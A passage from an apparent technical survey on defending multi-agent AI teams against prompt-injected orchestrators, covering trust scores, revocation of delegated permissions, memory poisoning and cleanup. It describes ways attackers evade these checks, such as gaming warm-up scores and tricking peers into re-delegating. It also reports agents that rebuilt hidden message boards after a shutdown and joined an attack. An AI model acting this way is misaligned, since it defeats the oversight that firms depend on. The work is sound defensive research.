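| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

When an attacker gave wrong answers from the start, frozen scores cut its average success rate from 0.22 to 0.07. Updated scores helped four of the five models, but attacks on the fifth, MiniMax, succeeded more often than with no scores. The paper nonetheless describes the improvement as consistent across models.

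Against the adaptive attacker, frozen scores raised the average attack success rate from 0.22 without scores to 0.73, and the rate for GPT-OSS-120B from 0.09 to 0.95. Adding random checks brought the average back to 0.22. Ministral and Qwen3 were then safer than with no defence, and the other three models were less safe. Abedini and colleagues conclude that continued updates are an effective countermeasure. They worked much better than frozen scores, but on these figures a team that expected an adaptive attacker would on average have done equally well without reputation scores.

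### Why frozen trust can be worse than none

Without scores, honest agents judged the attacker by its arguments, which those based on GPT-OSS-120B usually rejected. The scores gave these agents a reason to stop evaluating those arguments. An attacker that answers all ten warm-up questions correctly scores 1.0, while an honest agent that answers eight correctly scores 0.64. The recipients' instructions then tell them to rely on the attacker more than on any of their honest peers.

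The agents may also have misused the scores. In a fully connected group of six, each honest agent hears from four honest peers and the attacker. If those peers each got eight warm-up questions right, their scores total 2.56, so adding up the scores as instructed should favour the right answer. Yet the attacker's success rate averaged 0.95 over three network positions, which is possible only if it succeeded more than 80% of the time in each, including the fully connected groups. The agents probably followed whichever peer had the highest score instead of adding up the scores. If so, ordinary software should do the adding, as it did for the filter that Anand and Pappas tested.

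Abedini and colleagues call their adaptive attacker a worst case because it has to know when the warm-up takes place, but for prompt injection it may be close to the normal case. An honest agent earns its score by answering the warm-up questions correctly to the best of its ability. If it reads a poisoned page a week later, the attacker gets an agent with a good record without having to know about the warm-up. The main difference is that this agent has an honest score, perhaps 0.64 or 0.81, rather than the perfect score of an attacker that prepared for the test.

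An agent's good record is weak evidence that nobody has captured it since it earned that record. Ten correct answers show that the agent is competent at questions of that kind, but not how it would respond to hidden instructions. A firm could include injections among its test questions, but passing them would show only how the agent behaved on the day of the test.

Random checks help most against an attacker that misbehaves repeatedly. If the program checks a fifth of the questions, an attacker that lies on ten of them has an 11% chance of avoiding every check, while an attacker that needs only one false answer, such as an account number, has an 80% chance. Checking all large payments and few small ones would make more sense than checking both at the same rate.

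The scoring rule has another gap that the experiments didn't test. The program scores only an agent's first answer, so an attacker could always begin with the right answer and then claim to have changed its mind. It would keep a perfect score while arguing for the wrong option in every later round. Scoring the final answers as well would catch this, but it would also lower the scores of honest agents that the attacker had persuaded.

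### Depending on a scorer

The experiment had a central scorer with the right answers, which agent teams often lack. The firm could approximate this by mixing in invoices whose correct account numbers it already knows. Those tests would show whether the finance agent notices a changed account number for an existing supplier. They would be much less useful for judging whether the web reader can recognise a false page from a new supplier, because the firm has no answer key for suppliers it hasn't found yet. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might target only decisions that the warm-up questions don't cover.

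The tests also have to look like real work. An agent that can tell tests from real work can behave well only during tests, so random timing offers no protection.

The scorer becomes a highly trusted component, because anyone who controls it can give an attacker a perfect score. A simple program that compares answers with a key is hard to attack through injected text, but a language model that grades written reports has to read any text injected into them. DecentLLMs spreads the grading over several evaluators, and Jo and Park suggest that its stored evaluations could later help decide which agents remain in the group. A dishonest majority of evaluators could then remove honest workers permanently.

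### Detecting suspicious agents

Other defences look for signs of an attack in the agents' messages, without needing an answer key. Abedini and colleagues describe two from 2025. G-Safeguard represents the conversation as a graph of which agent said what to whom, uses a graph neural network to look for unusual patterns, and isolates agents that appear compromised. The other estimates each message's credibility from a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of a text affects the model's processing of the rest.

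The two methods suit different problems. Isolating an agent makes sense if an attacker controls it, because its next message is also likely to be harmful. An honest relay may pass on one false notice among a hundred useful reports, so rejecting that message and keeping the agent is better. The attention method also requires access to the model's internals. A firm has this access if it runs an open-weight model itself, but usually not if it uses a model through a commercial service.

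Neither method necessarily catches an attacker that has learned to look normal. A false account number in the usual report format may differ from the true one only in its digits. A graph of the conversation might reveal an agent that suddenly contacts agents it has never dealt with, but it might miss a compromised orchestrator, which normally contacts every agent. Tests against attackers that don't know about a defence can also be badly misleading, as they were for frozen trust scores.

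Abedini and colleagues note that isolation methods gain safety by giving up connections between agents. In a star network, isolating a leaf removes one worker, but isolating the orchestrator at the hub cuts every agent off from every other. An attacker who can't capture the orchestrator might therefore make it look compromised, so that the detector isolates it and shuts down the team.

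## Withdrawing permission from an agent

A low reputation score or an alert can lead other agents to stop trusting an orchestrator, but it doesn't change what the orchestrator is permitted to do. If a firm has given the orchestrator permission to use the payment system, it can keep paying invoices after the other agents start to ignore it, so the firm also has to withdraw that permission. This can be difficult because the orchestrator may have passed the permission on to other agents or started work that will continue after it loses permission.

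### Four things a firm can revoke

Delegations form a graph that starts at a root, a person or organisation whose authority the system takes as given. An arrow runs from each party that grants a permission to the agent that receives it. In the team of six, the firm is the root. One arrow runs from the firm to the orchestrator, and five more from the orchestrator to the other agents. The finance agent may pay invoices because a path of arrows leads to it from the firm. Each permission has its own graph, so a path for payments doesn't let the finance agent change code.

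To withdraw a permission, the firm can revoke any of four things:

| What the firm revokes | What stops | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A credential, such as a login token | Use of that token | The agent may hold other tokens, including some it obtained with this one |
| An agent | Everything the agent may do, whoever granted it | Legitimate work for other parties stops too |
| A single delegation | The permission that one party gave another | The recipient may have the same permission from someone else |
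| A delegation and everything below it | The recipient's permission and all permissions it passed on | Agents with another valid source of permission lose it as well |

If every agent has only one superior, revoking a delegation properly means also revoking every delegation below it, because the agents below have no other source of permission. Deciding what to revoke is harder when several orchestrators share a specialist.

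### VERA's rule

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, proposed a rule for such cases in August. Revoking a delegation should remove permission from exactly those agents whose every path from a root used it. If G is the graph, e is the revoked delegation and reach(G) is the set of agents that a root can reach by following the arrows, then

agents that lose permission = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

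Software can find these agents by searching the graph twice, once with the delegation and once without it.

Suppose a company authorises two orchestrators, A and B. Both authorise C, a specialist they share, and C authorises D.

| Revoked | Who loses permission under VERA's rule | Who loses it if everything below goes too |
|---|---|---|
| A's delegation to C | Nobody | C and D |
| B's delegation to C | Nobody | C and D |
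| Both of these delegations | C and D | C and D |
| The company's delegation to A | A | A, C and D |

When A withdraws its delegation, C still has permission from B. Cutting off C and D anyway is over-revocation, which interrupts work that B still authorizes.

The opposite error, under-revocation, can occur when a chain crosses organisations. Suppose B had never authorised C, and D belonged to another company. Withdrawing A's delegation should then stop both C and D. But if A's company can search only its own records, it will stop C and miss D. D will then keep a permission that no longer has a valid source.

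Software can't reliably find the combined effect of several revocations by working out each one separately and adding up the results. In the third row of the table, revoking either delegation to C alone removes no agents, but revoking both removes C and D. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 39,991 sets of two to four delegations to the same agent in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. Software can avoid this error by updating the graph after each revocation, but separate services that work from the same old copy can still make it. This is most likely in an emergency, when a firm withdraws many delegations at once.

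### Replaying real workflows

Liu and colleagues also tested the rule on agent teams built with LangGraph, a widely used framework. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times and turned the recorded calls between agents into signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received permission from more than one other agent. In eight of those 13, the sharing crossed organisational boundaries.

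The researchers then withdrew 1,960 delegations one at a time. Removing everything below the delegation gave the right result 35.7% of the time, and cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where that agent had another valid path. Revocation within a single organisation was right 49.0% of the time and was incomplete in all 880 cases where the effects crossed an organisational boundary. VERA's rule was always right because the researchers used it to define the right result.

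The tests of VERA's signed records are more informative. These records let an outside party check who has lost permission without holding the whole graph or asking a central server. The checking software accepted all 500 valid proofs and rejected all 760 attempts to use an unauthorised signature or hide a delegation. The 500 proofs came from only 25 different cases, so they are stronger evidence that the software is consistent than that it can handle varied cases.

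Sharing may be common in real software. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications, and 31 of them contained a step that more than one other step could lead to. But the graphs show the order in which steps can run, which is only indirect evidence of who gives permission to whom.

VERA covers only policies under which one valid path is enough. If two managers must both approve a payment, losing either approval should remove the permission, which requires a different formula. The design also leaves out how quickly news of a revocation travels, and it assumes organisations do not sign contradictory records.

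### When the surviving path serves the attacker

Letting C keep its permission because B still authorises it makes sense when A's project has ended. It is much riskier when an attacker has captured A. An attacker who expects to lose A could have A tell B that A will soon be offline and ask B to authorise C for payments. B trusts A and agrees, which makes B a confused deputy. When the company discovers the capture and revokes A, VERA's rule preserves C's permission because B's delegation is valid and correctly signed. C may also have followed injected text from A, in which case C is compromised regardless of who authorised it.

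A list of current permissions can't show whether an agent has a second source of authorisation. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export with its manager's permission, after which the organisation revokes the manager's permission. The export should stop if the agent depended on the manager, but it may go ahead if the organisation had also authorised the agent directly. Before the revocation, the same agents have the same permissions in both cases.

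Choi and colleagues prove that the number of such hidden differences grows very quickly. With ten agents and one permission, at least 2^45 situations (about 35 trillion) are identical in who can pass permission to whom but require different decisions later. Yet a record of only 45 yes-or-no entries is enough to distinguish these situations.

Language models are poor at working out the consequences of withdrawing permission. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models pairs of cases that required opposite decisions. Given only a short extract of the events, the models got both decisions right in at most two of 16 pairs. When trusted software also supplied the decision, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. Ordinary software should therefore keep the record and make the decision.

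A record of who authorised C still doesn't show why B did so, so the company also needs to know what B had read. It could estimate the earliest time the attacker might have captured A, then suspend every delegation made since then by agents that had read A's messages. A person could review these delegations and restore the sound ones. In a star network, this approach would suspend nearly every recent delegation, because all the agents read the orchestrator's messages.

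### When to revoke the whole agent

Revoking a single delegation suits an ordinary change, such as the end of a project. An attacker who controls an agent may use any of its permissions, whoever granted them, so the firm should then revoke the agent itself. Liu and colleagues likewise consider this appropriate when someone has stolen an agent's cryptographic key. In the graph, revoking an agent means removing every delegation to it at the same time. Other agents then lose permission if all their paths ran through the revoked agent.

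Withdrawing permission from an orchestrator at the hub of a star network also withdraws it from every other agent on the team. The firm would have to authorise those agents again before they could continue.

*Optional Traps* (2026) tested whole-agent revocation against a group of attacking AI agents. The defenders planted a fake credential and automatically revoked any agent that used it. They caught three agents between 39 and 59 seconds after serving the fake credential and denied the 58 requests those agents made afterwards, while other agents kept their access. No agent exported any data, but the defence may not be the reason, because all 90 attempts used an address that didn't exist. In another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the fake credential instead and lost its access. An agent's use of a forbidden credential is therefore good evidence that something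 is wrong, but it doesn't prove that an attacker controls the agent.

### Why work continues after an agent stops

Stopping an agent may not stop the action it is already performing. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks using small programs without a language model. In all six, an action could take effect after the program had received confirmation that the run was cancelled. Five of the frameworks could pause for a person's approval, but in all five, another action from the same step could take effect during the pause, before a rejection could prevent it.

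In tests designed to provoke this problem with approvals, real models triggered it in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the problem didn't appear, but injected text could trigger it reliably. Khan's remedy is to pass every action through a separate program that refuses those from a cancelled run. This blocked all the failures Khan had measured, provided no action could bypass the program.

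An agent may also have pending requests with services outside the framework. Suppose the finance agent has ordered the bank to pay the attacker on Friday, and on Thursday the firm stops the agent and revokes its token. If the bank checked the token only when it accepted the order, it will still pay. The agent might also have used its token to obtain another one, or reserved funds that a different program can use to make a payment.

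Activity can resume after a shutdown, as it did in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal security test in which agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. They had legitimate credentials for a shared software repository and used it as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

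Bad information can also keep causing harm after its source has stopped. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart home, where a planning agent gave an assistant a corrupted schedule for a lamp. A separate agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. The table shows average results from five runs in which an alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work.

| Response to the alert | Lamp commands based on the bad schedule | Commands from the unaffected agent |
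|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Block the schedule at its source | 13 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future messages, as G-Safeguard does | 11 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team, including the assistant | 0 | 10 |
| Block commands to all devices | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock | 0 | 10 |

Airlock records what each agent has read and traces bad information to the actions that depend on it. In its more selective mode, it withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp. The assistant continued to answer questions, but many of its answers relied on the bad schedule. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the schedule prevented every bad lamp command and kept all 45 of the assistant's answers correct, compared with nine under Airlock. Airlock depends on another system to raise the alert, and Zhan and colleagues did not design it for agents that try to evade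 it.

### Checking that a withdrawn permission has no effects left

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, published a protocol in September for establishing when a withdrawn permission can no longer cause any new action. They call this state root-scoped quiescence, because it concerns permission from one root and allows work under other roots to continue. In the payment example, the protocol would work as follows:

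1. **Cut.** The firm's ledger retires the current version of the permission, say version 7, in a single recorded step. From then on, nobody can issue or extend permission under version 7. The ledger also fixes the list of services and message channels that the firm must check.
2. **Fences.** The bank and every other service on the list set up their own barriers. Each refuses any action under version 7 that reaches its barrier afterwards, and gives the firm a signed receipt for each relevant action it accepted before.
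3. **Accounting.** The firm accounts for every job, token and reservation that depends on version 7. Each must have ended, lost its ability to cause further actions, or moved to another valid permission. Each message between services has a unique number, and the software matches every message sent with a record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.

The fences are necessary because the withdrawal takes effect in the firm's ledger, while the bank may still be acting on permission it received earlier. Messages also need to be accounted for, because two services can each truthfully report that they have no work left while a message containing a new job is travelling between them.

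If the bank checks permission again before making Friday's payment, its fence will stop the payment. If the bank made its final decision when it accepted the order, the payment will go ahead, the bank will issue a receipt, and the firm will have to seek a refund separately.

The protocol has three possible verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** the evidence is complete, and the retired permission can't cause any new action at the listed services.
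- **Not quiescent:** the evidence shows that something is still live, such as an open job or a message without a recorded outcome.
- **Indeterminate:** evidence is missing or contradictory, so the firm can't tell.

Waiting longer never turns an indeterminate verdict into a quiescent one. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service can neither list its pending work nor block it, an outside observer can't tell whether it has a delayed job. MCP and A2A treat cancellation as a request, so a firm using them would need additional evidence from each service. For many existing services, the verdict would probably be indeterminate.

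Suppose A assigned a job to a shared agent, C, and then lost its permission, but B has independent authority to permit the same job. C can't continue just because B also authorises it for some work. The software must check B's permission for this job and record the switch from A's authority to B's in one step, without widening what the job may do. This prevents "root laundering", Zhu and Wang's term for C passing off A's leftover work as B's. It doesn't establish that B's permission was honestly obtained, so an attacker who deceived B earlier could still benefit.

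Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, and all came out as expected. A late action went through in the two cases with cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut but no fence. With both a cut and a fence, the protected service refused the action, even after a restart or when another process had an outdated copy of the ledger. A separate checking program gave the same result in all 17 cases and rejected 44 altered records. The tests ran on a local ledger with simulated actions and no outside services. They show that the logic works, but not whether a real bank or cloud provider could supply the evidence the protocol needs.

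### Permissions that expire

A firm can also limit the damage in advance by issuing credentials that soon expire. If an agent acts v times a minute, its credential lasts T minutes and news of a revocation takes d minutes to arrive, Liu and colleagues suggest allowing for up to

v × (T + d)

actions after the firm withdraws permission. At two payments a minute and a delay of one minute, an hour-long credential allows 122 payments, and a five-minute one allows 12.

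An attacker might respond to a time limit by working faster, so a limit on the number of actions helps too. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated permissions with both limits in a chain of delegations three levels deep. After a payment agent was compromised, some actions went through while the revocation spread, but their number stayed within the calculated bound. A firm would also need to limit the total amount of money the agent can send, since an attacker may want only one large payment.

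*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a related method called heartbeat-bound credentials. A subagent's credential works only while the subagent keeps receiving fresh proof that its parent is active. Cutting off the parent therefore soon cuts off its subagents too, even if they receive no notice of the revocation. But a captured orchestrator is still active, so its subagents keep their permissions until someone discovers the capture.

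*Agent Authenticator* (2026) ties short-lived tokens to a key that each agent holds in secure hardware, so a stolen token is useless without the key. Prompt injection gets around this protection because it can make the agent use its own key on the attacker's behalf.

### Permissions that narrow

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats delegation as a chain of conditional grants, each narrower than the one before, so an agent can't pass on more permission than it has. The system checks the conditions whenever an agent acts, whereas an ordinary access token's contents stay fixed once it is issued. If a firm lets its orchestrator approve payments of up to $5,000 to existing suppliers, the orchestrator can't authorise the finance agent to pay $6,000, or to pay anyone who isn't an existing supplier. These limits apply even if an attacker controls the orchestrator and nobody has noticed.

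Narrowing each grant doesn't limit the total. An orchestrator with a $5,000 limit could start ten subagents and give each the same limit, and together they could spend $50,000 unless they all draw on one budget.

Narrow permissions are also hard to write in advance. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the agent receives its permissions, because it chooses resources and tools as it learns more. For instance, a rule that allowed payments only to existing suppliers would have stopped the team of six from paying the new supplier it was asked to find.

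### Restricting agents before formal revocation

Expiry and narrowing work without anyone detecting an attack, but they can't respond to new evidence. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, published a design in November that restricts agents as soon as the system accepts a warning, while their credentials remain valid. It distinguishes D, everything an agent may do under its delegation, from E(t), what it may do at time t:

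E(t) ⊆ D

A warning can shrink E(t), and a recovery can restore it, but neither can extend it beyond D.

Suppose the finance agent is allowed to view accounts and pay invoices, and a monitor reports that the orchestrator may be compromised. The firm's policy might let the finance agent keep viewing accounts but block payments that depend on the orchestrator's authority. If the web reader, which works under the orchestrator, opens a suspicious page, the system can also restrict the orchestrator's work on that task without affecting its other tasks. For serious cases, the design has a "jail" mode that allows only a short list of harmless actions.

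Khan and Syed tie each request to the path of delegations that supports it, and an agent can't switch paths just to escape a restriction. When A and B both authorise C, a warning about A could block C's work for A even though B's delegation remained valid, and C could continue the work B had assigned. If A had deceived B into assigning that work, the policy would have to restrict B's path as well.

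Because a restriction is easy to reverse, a firm can act on weaker evidence than it would need to revoke an agent. The legitimate agent that used the planted credential in *Optional Traps* might have lost only its riskier permissions until someone had investigated. But Agent-ZTA blocks an action if a required report on the agent's condition is missing or out of date, so an attacker who can interrupt those reports could stop a firm's payments without capturing any agent. The design also can't recall an action already in progress. Khan and Syed support the design with worked examples but no experiments, and they acknowledge that an existing policy system might do as well if it received the same warnings.

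## Designing deference that can be withdrawn

To fully withdraw deference from a captured orchestrator, a firm has to revoke its permissions and also correct the information it gave other agents. Otherwise, those agents may still act on that information with their own permissions. In the team of six, for example, the attacker's account number would still be in the shared notes after the firm cut off the orchestrator.

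### How long a false belief lasts

The Friedkin–Johnsen model gives an estimate. Suppose an attacker at the hub of a star has moved a leaf's belief away from its prior, s. The firm removes the hub, and the trust weight that the leaf gave the hub passes to the leaf's own current view. The update rule used by Abedini and colleagues then reduces to

b(t + 1) = γs + (1 − γ)b(t)

so the remaining distortion after t rounds is

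b(t) − s = (1 − γ)^t × (b(0) − s)

Each round, the distortion shrinks by a factor of one minus the leaf's stubbornness, γ.

| Stubbornness (γ) | Distortion left after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Rounds until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | Never |
| 0.05 | 77% | 60% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 11% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | 7 |

An agent with no attachment to its prior never recovers on its own. Communication among the leaves doesn't help if the attacker has misled them all equally, because they all share the same error. Replacing the hub with one that has correct information helps a great deal. If the leaves' priors are also correct, the remaining distortion is multiplied by (1 − γ)α each round, where γ is attachment to the prior and α is retention. With γ at 0.2 and α at 0.5, about 1% of the distortion remains after five rounds. With γ at zero, about 3% remains.

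These are predictions, since Abedini and colleagues did not remove an attacker partway through a discussion. Real agents may recover more slowly because the attacker's messages stay in their context windows. The agents also have no useful prior about a new supplier's account number. Restarting each agent with an empty context solves both problems, but only if its files contain nothing from the attacker.

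### Cleaning up memory and code

In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, injected text survived context wipes in the files that agents kept. Many memory systems also keep withdrawn facts for audits and only mark them as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether this mark protects agents. They gave five memory systems an old policy that allowed something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, and a new policy that forbade it.

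Two of the systems returned both policies and always ranked the old one first, though one did so only under a non-default setting. Agents based on nine models then took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling them to ignore outdated facts only reduced the rate to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was outdated. A filter that removed withdrawn records before the agent read them reduced the rate to zero.

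The filter failed when the researchers saved an agent's harmful decision as a new record, because nobody had marked that record as withdrawn. Later agents on related tasks then took the harmful action in 72% to 83% of runs. That test was close to a worst case. When the memory system processed such decisions in its usual way, it kept only 12% of them, and later agents took the harmful action in 8% to 13% of runs.

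A firm therefore has to trace a bad fact into everything agents derived from it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair tool that does this. While an agent works, the surrounding software records which memories, tool results and earlier claims each step relied on. Once someone identifies a faulty memory, the tool deletes it and finds the steps that depended on it. It keeps any that an unaffected source also supported, and reruns the others if they matter to the final answer.

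The researchers tested the tool on 150 cases in which faulty memories had changed a GPT-4o agent's answer. They then had the agent answer the same question again using its repaired memory. The third column below combines their two measures.

| Repair | Answer corrected | Corrected, and still right when asked again | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe all memory | 41% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model decide what to repair | 77% | 68% | 9.8 |
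| Trace dependencies and rerun selected steps | 85% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Trace dependencies and rerun nearly every step | 84% | 78% | 24.0 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the second column, where their tool does best. After an attack, the third column matters more, because a false account number that returns with the next invoice costs as much as it did the first time. Rerunning nearly everything is then probably worthwhile, even though it takes four times as many model calls. The tool also keeps a step if one unaffected source supports part of it, so an attacker who planted the same falsehood in two places might evade it.

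Someone must also work out which memories are faulty. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks memories by whether the harm disappears without them and whether they look out of place. It substantially reduced attacks in its own tests, but a version that Wang and colleagues adapted for comparison removed only 31% of the faulty memories.

*memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways to clean a memory store containing 30 poisoned entries. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, scoring 0.64 on a scale where doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. Every automatic method short of wiping the store failed on harmful instructions inside otherwise useful memories from trusted sources. A captured orchestrator's notes are likely to be memories of this kind. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes weakening suspicious memories gradually because poisoned and useful memories are hard to separate.

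To undo a capture, a firm needs records of:

- who wrote each note, message and code change, and when
- what the writer had read by then
- which later notes, decisions and code relied on it
- an earlier version to return to
- every payment, email or other action outside the system

The records must also cover copies, because *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that contamination can return from summaries and search indexes after an apparent cleanup. Version-control software already keeps part of this history for code, although removing one change may break later changes that build on it. Some actions, such as sending an email that someone has since read, can't be reversed even if they are recorded.

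### Six design requirements

Cleaning up is easier if the firm has limited an agent's influence before an attacker captures it.

Agents should defer to one another only on particular decisions, with limits set by subject. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a trusted directory that may identify an approved recipient but can't authorise sending the material to anyone else. With such limits, an attacker who compromises a code-reviewing agent gains influence over code but not over payments. However, a firm has to write rules for every subject, and an orchestrator's work involves nearly all of them. Subjects also overlap. A compromised reviewer could approve a code change that alters the account number on outgoing payments, so the limits have to cover what a decision can affect as well as its topic.

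An agent's extra trust should expire unless someone renews it. This limits the damage from a captured agent even if nobody detects the capture. Shen and colleagues tested a similar idea on stored facts by running one memory system, mem0, twice on the same data. Agents took the harmful action in 42.1% of trials when mem0 returned expired records, and in none when it hid them. Renewing trust in agents would take more judgement than hiding an expired record, and people who renew many agents every week may stop looking closely. An attacker can also make a captured agent behave well until its trust is renewed.

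If the orchestrator attaches the invoice and the user's request to a payment instruction, the finance agent can check the instruction against them and has less need to trust the orchestrator. Checking takes time and model calls. Longer explanations also give an attacker more room to persuade, so the orchestrator should justify its instructions by pointing to evidence that it can't alter.

That evidence has to come from a separate source. Shen and colleagues gave a reviewer the same memory as an agent that had acted on a withdrawn policy, and had the reviewer answer its own question. The reviewer also chose the harmful action in 96.3% of those runs, and in 81.7% when the first agent had left no record of its decision. Much of this agreement probably arose because both agents ran on the same model, as agents in real teams often do.

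Capping the weight of any agent can keep every agent below the one-third limit for Byzantine faults. In a star network, however, a leaf hears only from the hub, so any weight the cap takes from the hub goes to the leaf's own current view. If the leaf has no prior, this only delays capture. The leaves therefore need other sources as well.

A cap also wastes expertise. Suppose a specialist is right 95% of the time, four other agents are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of all five is right 80% of the time. If an attacker makes the specialist always wrong, the vote is still right 48% of the time. If all errors are equally harmful, voting is better than following the specialist only when an attacker controls the specialist for more than 24% of decisions. If errors made under attack are a hundred times as harmful as other errors, that threshold falls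 to 0.3%. A cap therefore makes more sense for large payments than for routine technical questions.

**A working substitute.** A firm will hesitate to remove an orchestrator if doing so stops all work. A substitute orchestrator keeps the team running and, according to the opinion model, can also correct the other agents' beliefs much faster. It costs money to maintain. It may also fail when needed if it never does real work, so the firm could have the two agents take turns. A substitute that runs on the same model and reads the same notes may be vulnerable to the same injection.

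An orchestrator at the hub of a network can withhold the news of its own removal, so whatever removes it (the revoker) needs to be outside the network, with a separate connection to every agent and service. The trust scores in Abedini and colleagues' experiments also came from outside the network, but they changed an agent's influence without removing the agent. An outside revoker sees less of the team's work than its members do, so it may be slower to notice that an agent has been captured.

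Researchers have tested parts of these designs, but the full requirements remain proposals:

| Requirement | Closest evidence | Still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Limits by subject | Paul and Nandy's limits on tools blocked every route to extra permissions | Limiting which claims agents believe |
| Expiry by default | Hiding expired facts worked in mem0 | Trust in an agent that lapses unless renewed |
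| Checkable reasons | Recipients' own checks limited the damage in tests by Lee and colleagues | Checks on facts that recipients can't work out themselves |
| Cap on weight | Proofs for formal votes | A cap on informal influence |
| Working substitute | A prediction from the opinion model | Replacing a captured orchestrator during a task |
| Outside revoker | Trust scores set by the owner | Removing a captured orchestrator from a working team |

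### A safety lead that made teams safer

Concentrated deference can also protect a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had teams of Claude models write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team was arranged as a star, with a manager at the hub and eight coders around it. The researchers asked each team to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so they measured how far each team favoured safety.

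The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent, by an average of 24 percentage points across five models. The researchers then had the manager make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to edit any file. This raised the share caught by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Making every coder responsible for safety, sending all concerns to the manager, and adding reviewers did not reliably help.

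The lead seems to stop agents from leaving safety to one another. Coders in ordinary teams tested the finished program on real data, or tried to fix the harm they found, less often than coders in teams with a lead. Differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit, but the researchers only observed these behaviours and can't be sure that they caused the benefit.

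The benefit was much smaller on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The safety lead alone improved the safety score by 1.5 points, which could be chance, and the lead and specification together improved it by 8.5 points. All the models were Claude, and no team included an attacker. An attacker who took control of this safety lead could edit any file in the project.

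A firm could probably make the lead easier to remove. The lead was connected to only one other agent, so removing it would not disconnect the rest. Its appointment could end with the project, and a deputy could run the same tests. The firm could also replace the lead's power to edit every file with the power to block the release and ask other coders for changes.

It is unclear whether this weaker lead would be as useful. Sending concerns to the manager, who could not edit files, did not reliably help, but that arrangement relied on the coders to notice problems first. Researchers could compare leads with and without editing power, then remove each lead halfway through the work. By then the other coders may have stopped checking because the lead does it, which could leave the team less safe than one that never had a lead.

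### Who watches the revoker

A component that can remove any agent is itself highly trusted. One safeguard is to let it withdraw permissions but never grant them, so that an attacker who takes control of it can stop payments but not make them. Removing an agent must also not loosen any rule. If the team releases code without review whenever it has no reviewer, an attacker can remove the reviewer and then release anything. The team should instead hold all code until a new reviewer approves it.

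The revoker, like a program that scores agents, should be ordinary software that reads fixed fields, so that injected text can't give it instructions. It can respond to a clear sign of compromise, such as a payment to an unlisted account, but will miss subtler ones. It could therefore suspend an agent for an hour on its own and leave permanent removal to two people. People make mistakes too, but injected text can't take control of them as it can a language model.

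### Framing an honest agent

An attacker may try to get an honest agent removed, perhaps because that agent is the most likely to expose the attack. Suppose the firm suspends an agent when k of its n agents report it, and the attacker controls f of them. If k is greater than f, the attacker's agents can't get an honest agent suspended on their own. If k is at most n − f, the honest agents can suspend one the attacker controls. Both conditions can hold only if the attacker controls fewer than half the agents. With six agents, one of them controlled by the attacker, any k from two to five works.

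The honest agents still have to notice the attack, and the attacker may fool them into reporting the wrong agent. If the web reader accurately quotes a page full of hidden instructions, several other agents may conclude that an attacker controls the web reader. Requiring more reports doesn't help when they are all based on the same misleading message.

Shen and colleagues ran into a similar problem without any attacker. An early version of their software for hiding outdated facts inferred which of two conflicting policies was older from the order of search results. With one memory system, it hid the valid policy and kept the withdrawn one, raising the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 100%. The final version hides a fact only if there is evidence that it is out of date, and otherwise keeps both facts and reports the conflict. When memory systems had to identify from ordinary text which policy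 had replaced which, this version still hid 22 of 132 valid records.

When two dated records conflict, the final version also treats the older one as outdated. An attacker who can write to the memory could therefore add a new false policy, and the software would hide the true one. To prevent this, the software would have to check whether the writer had authority to replace the old policy.

### When removal costs too much

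DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Browsers trust any site that such a company vouches for, so an attacker who can issue certificates in its name can impersonate almost any site. On 29 August 2011, it became public that someone had used a false DigiNotar certificate for Google's websites against internet users in Iran, according to the *Interim Report* by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach. DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening.

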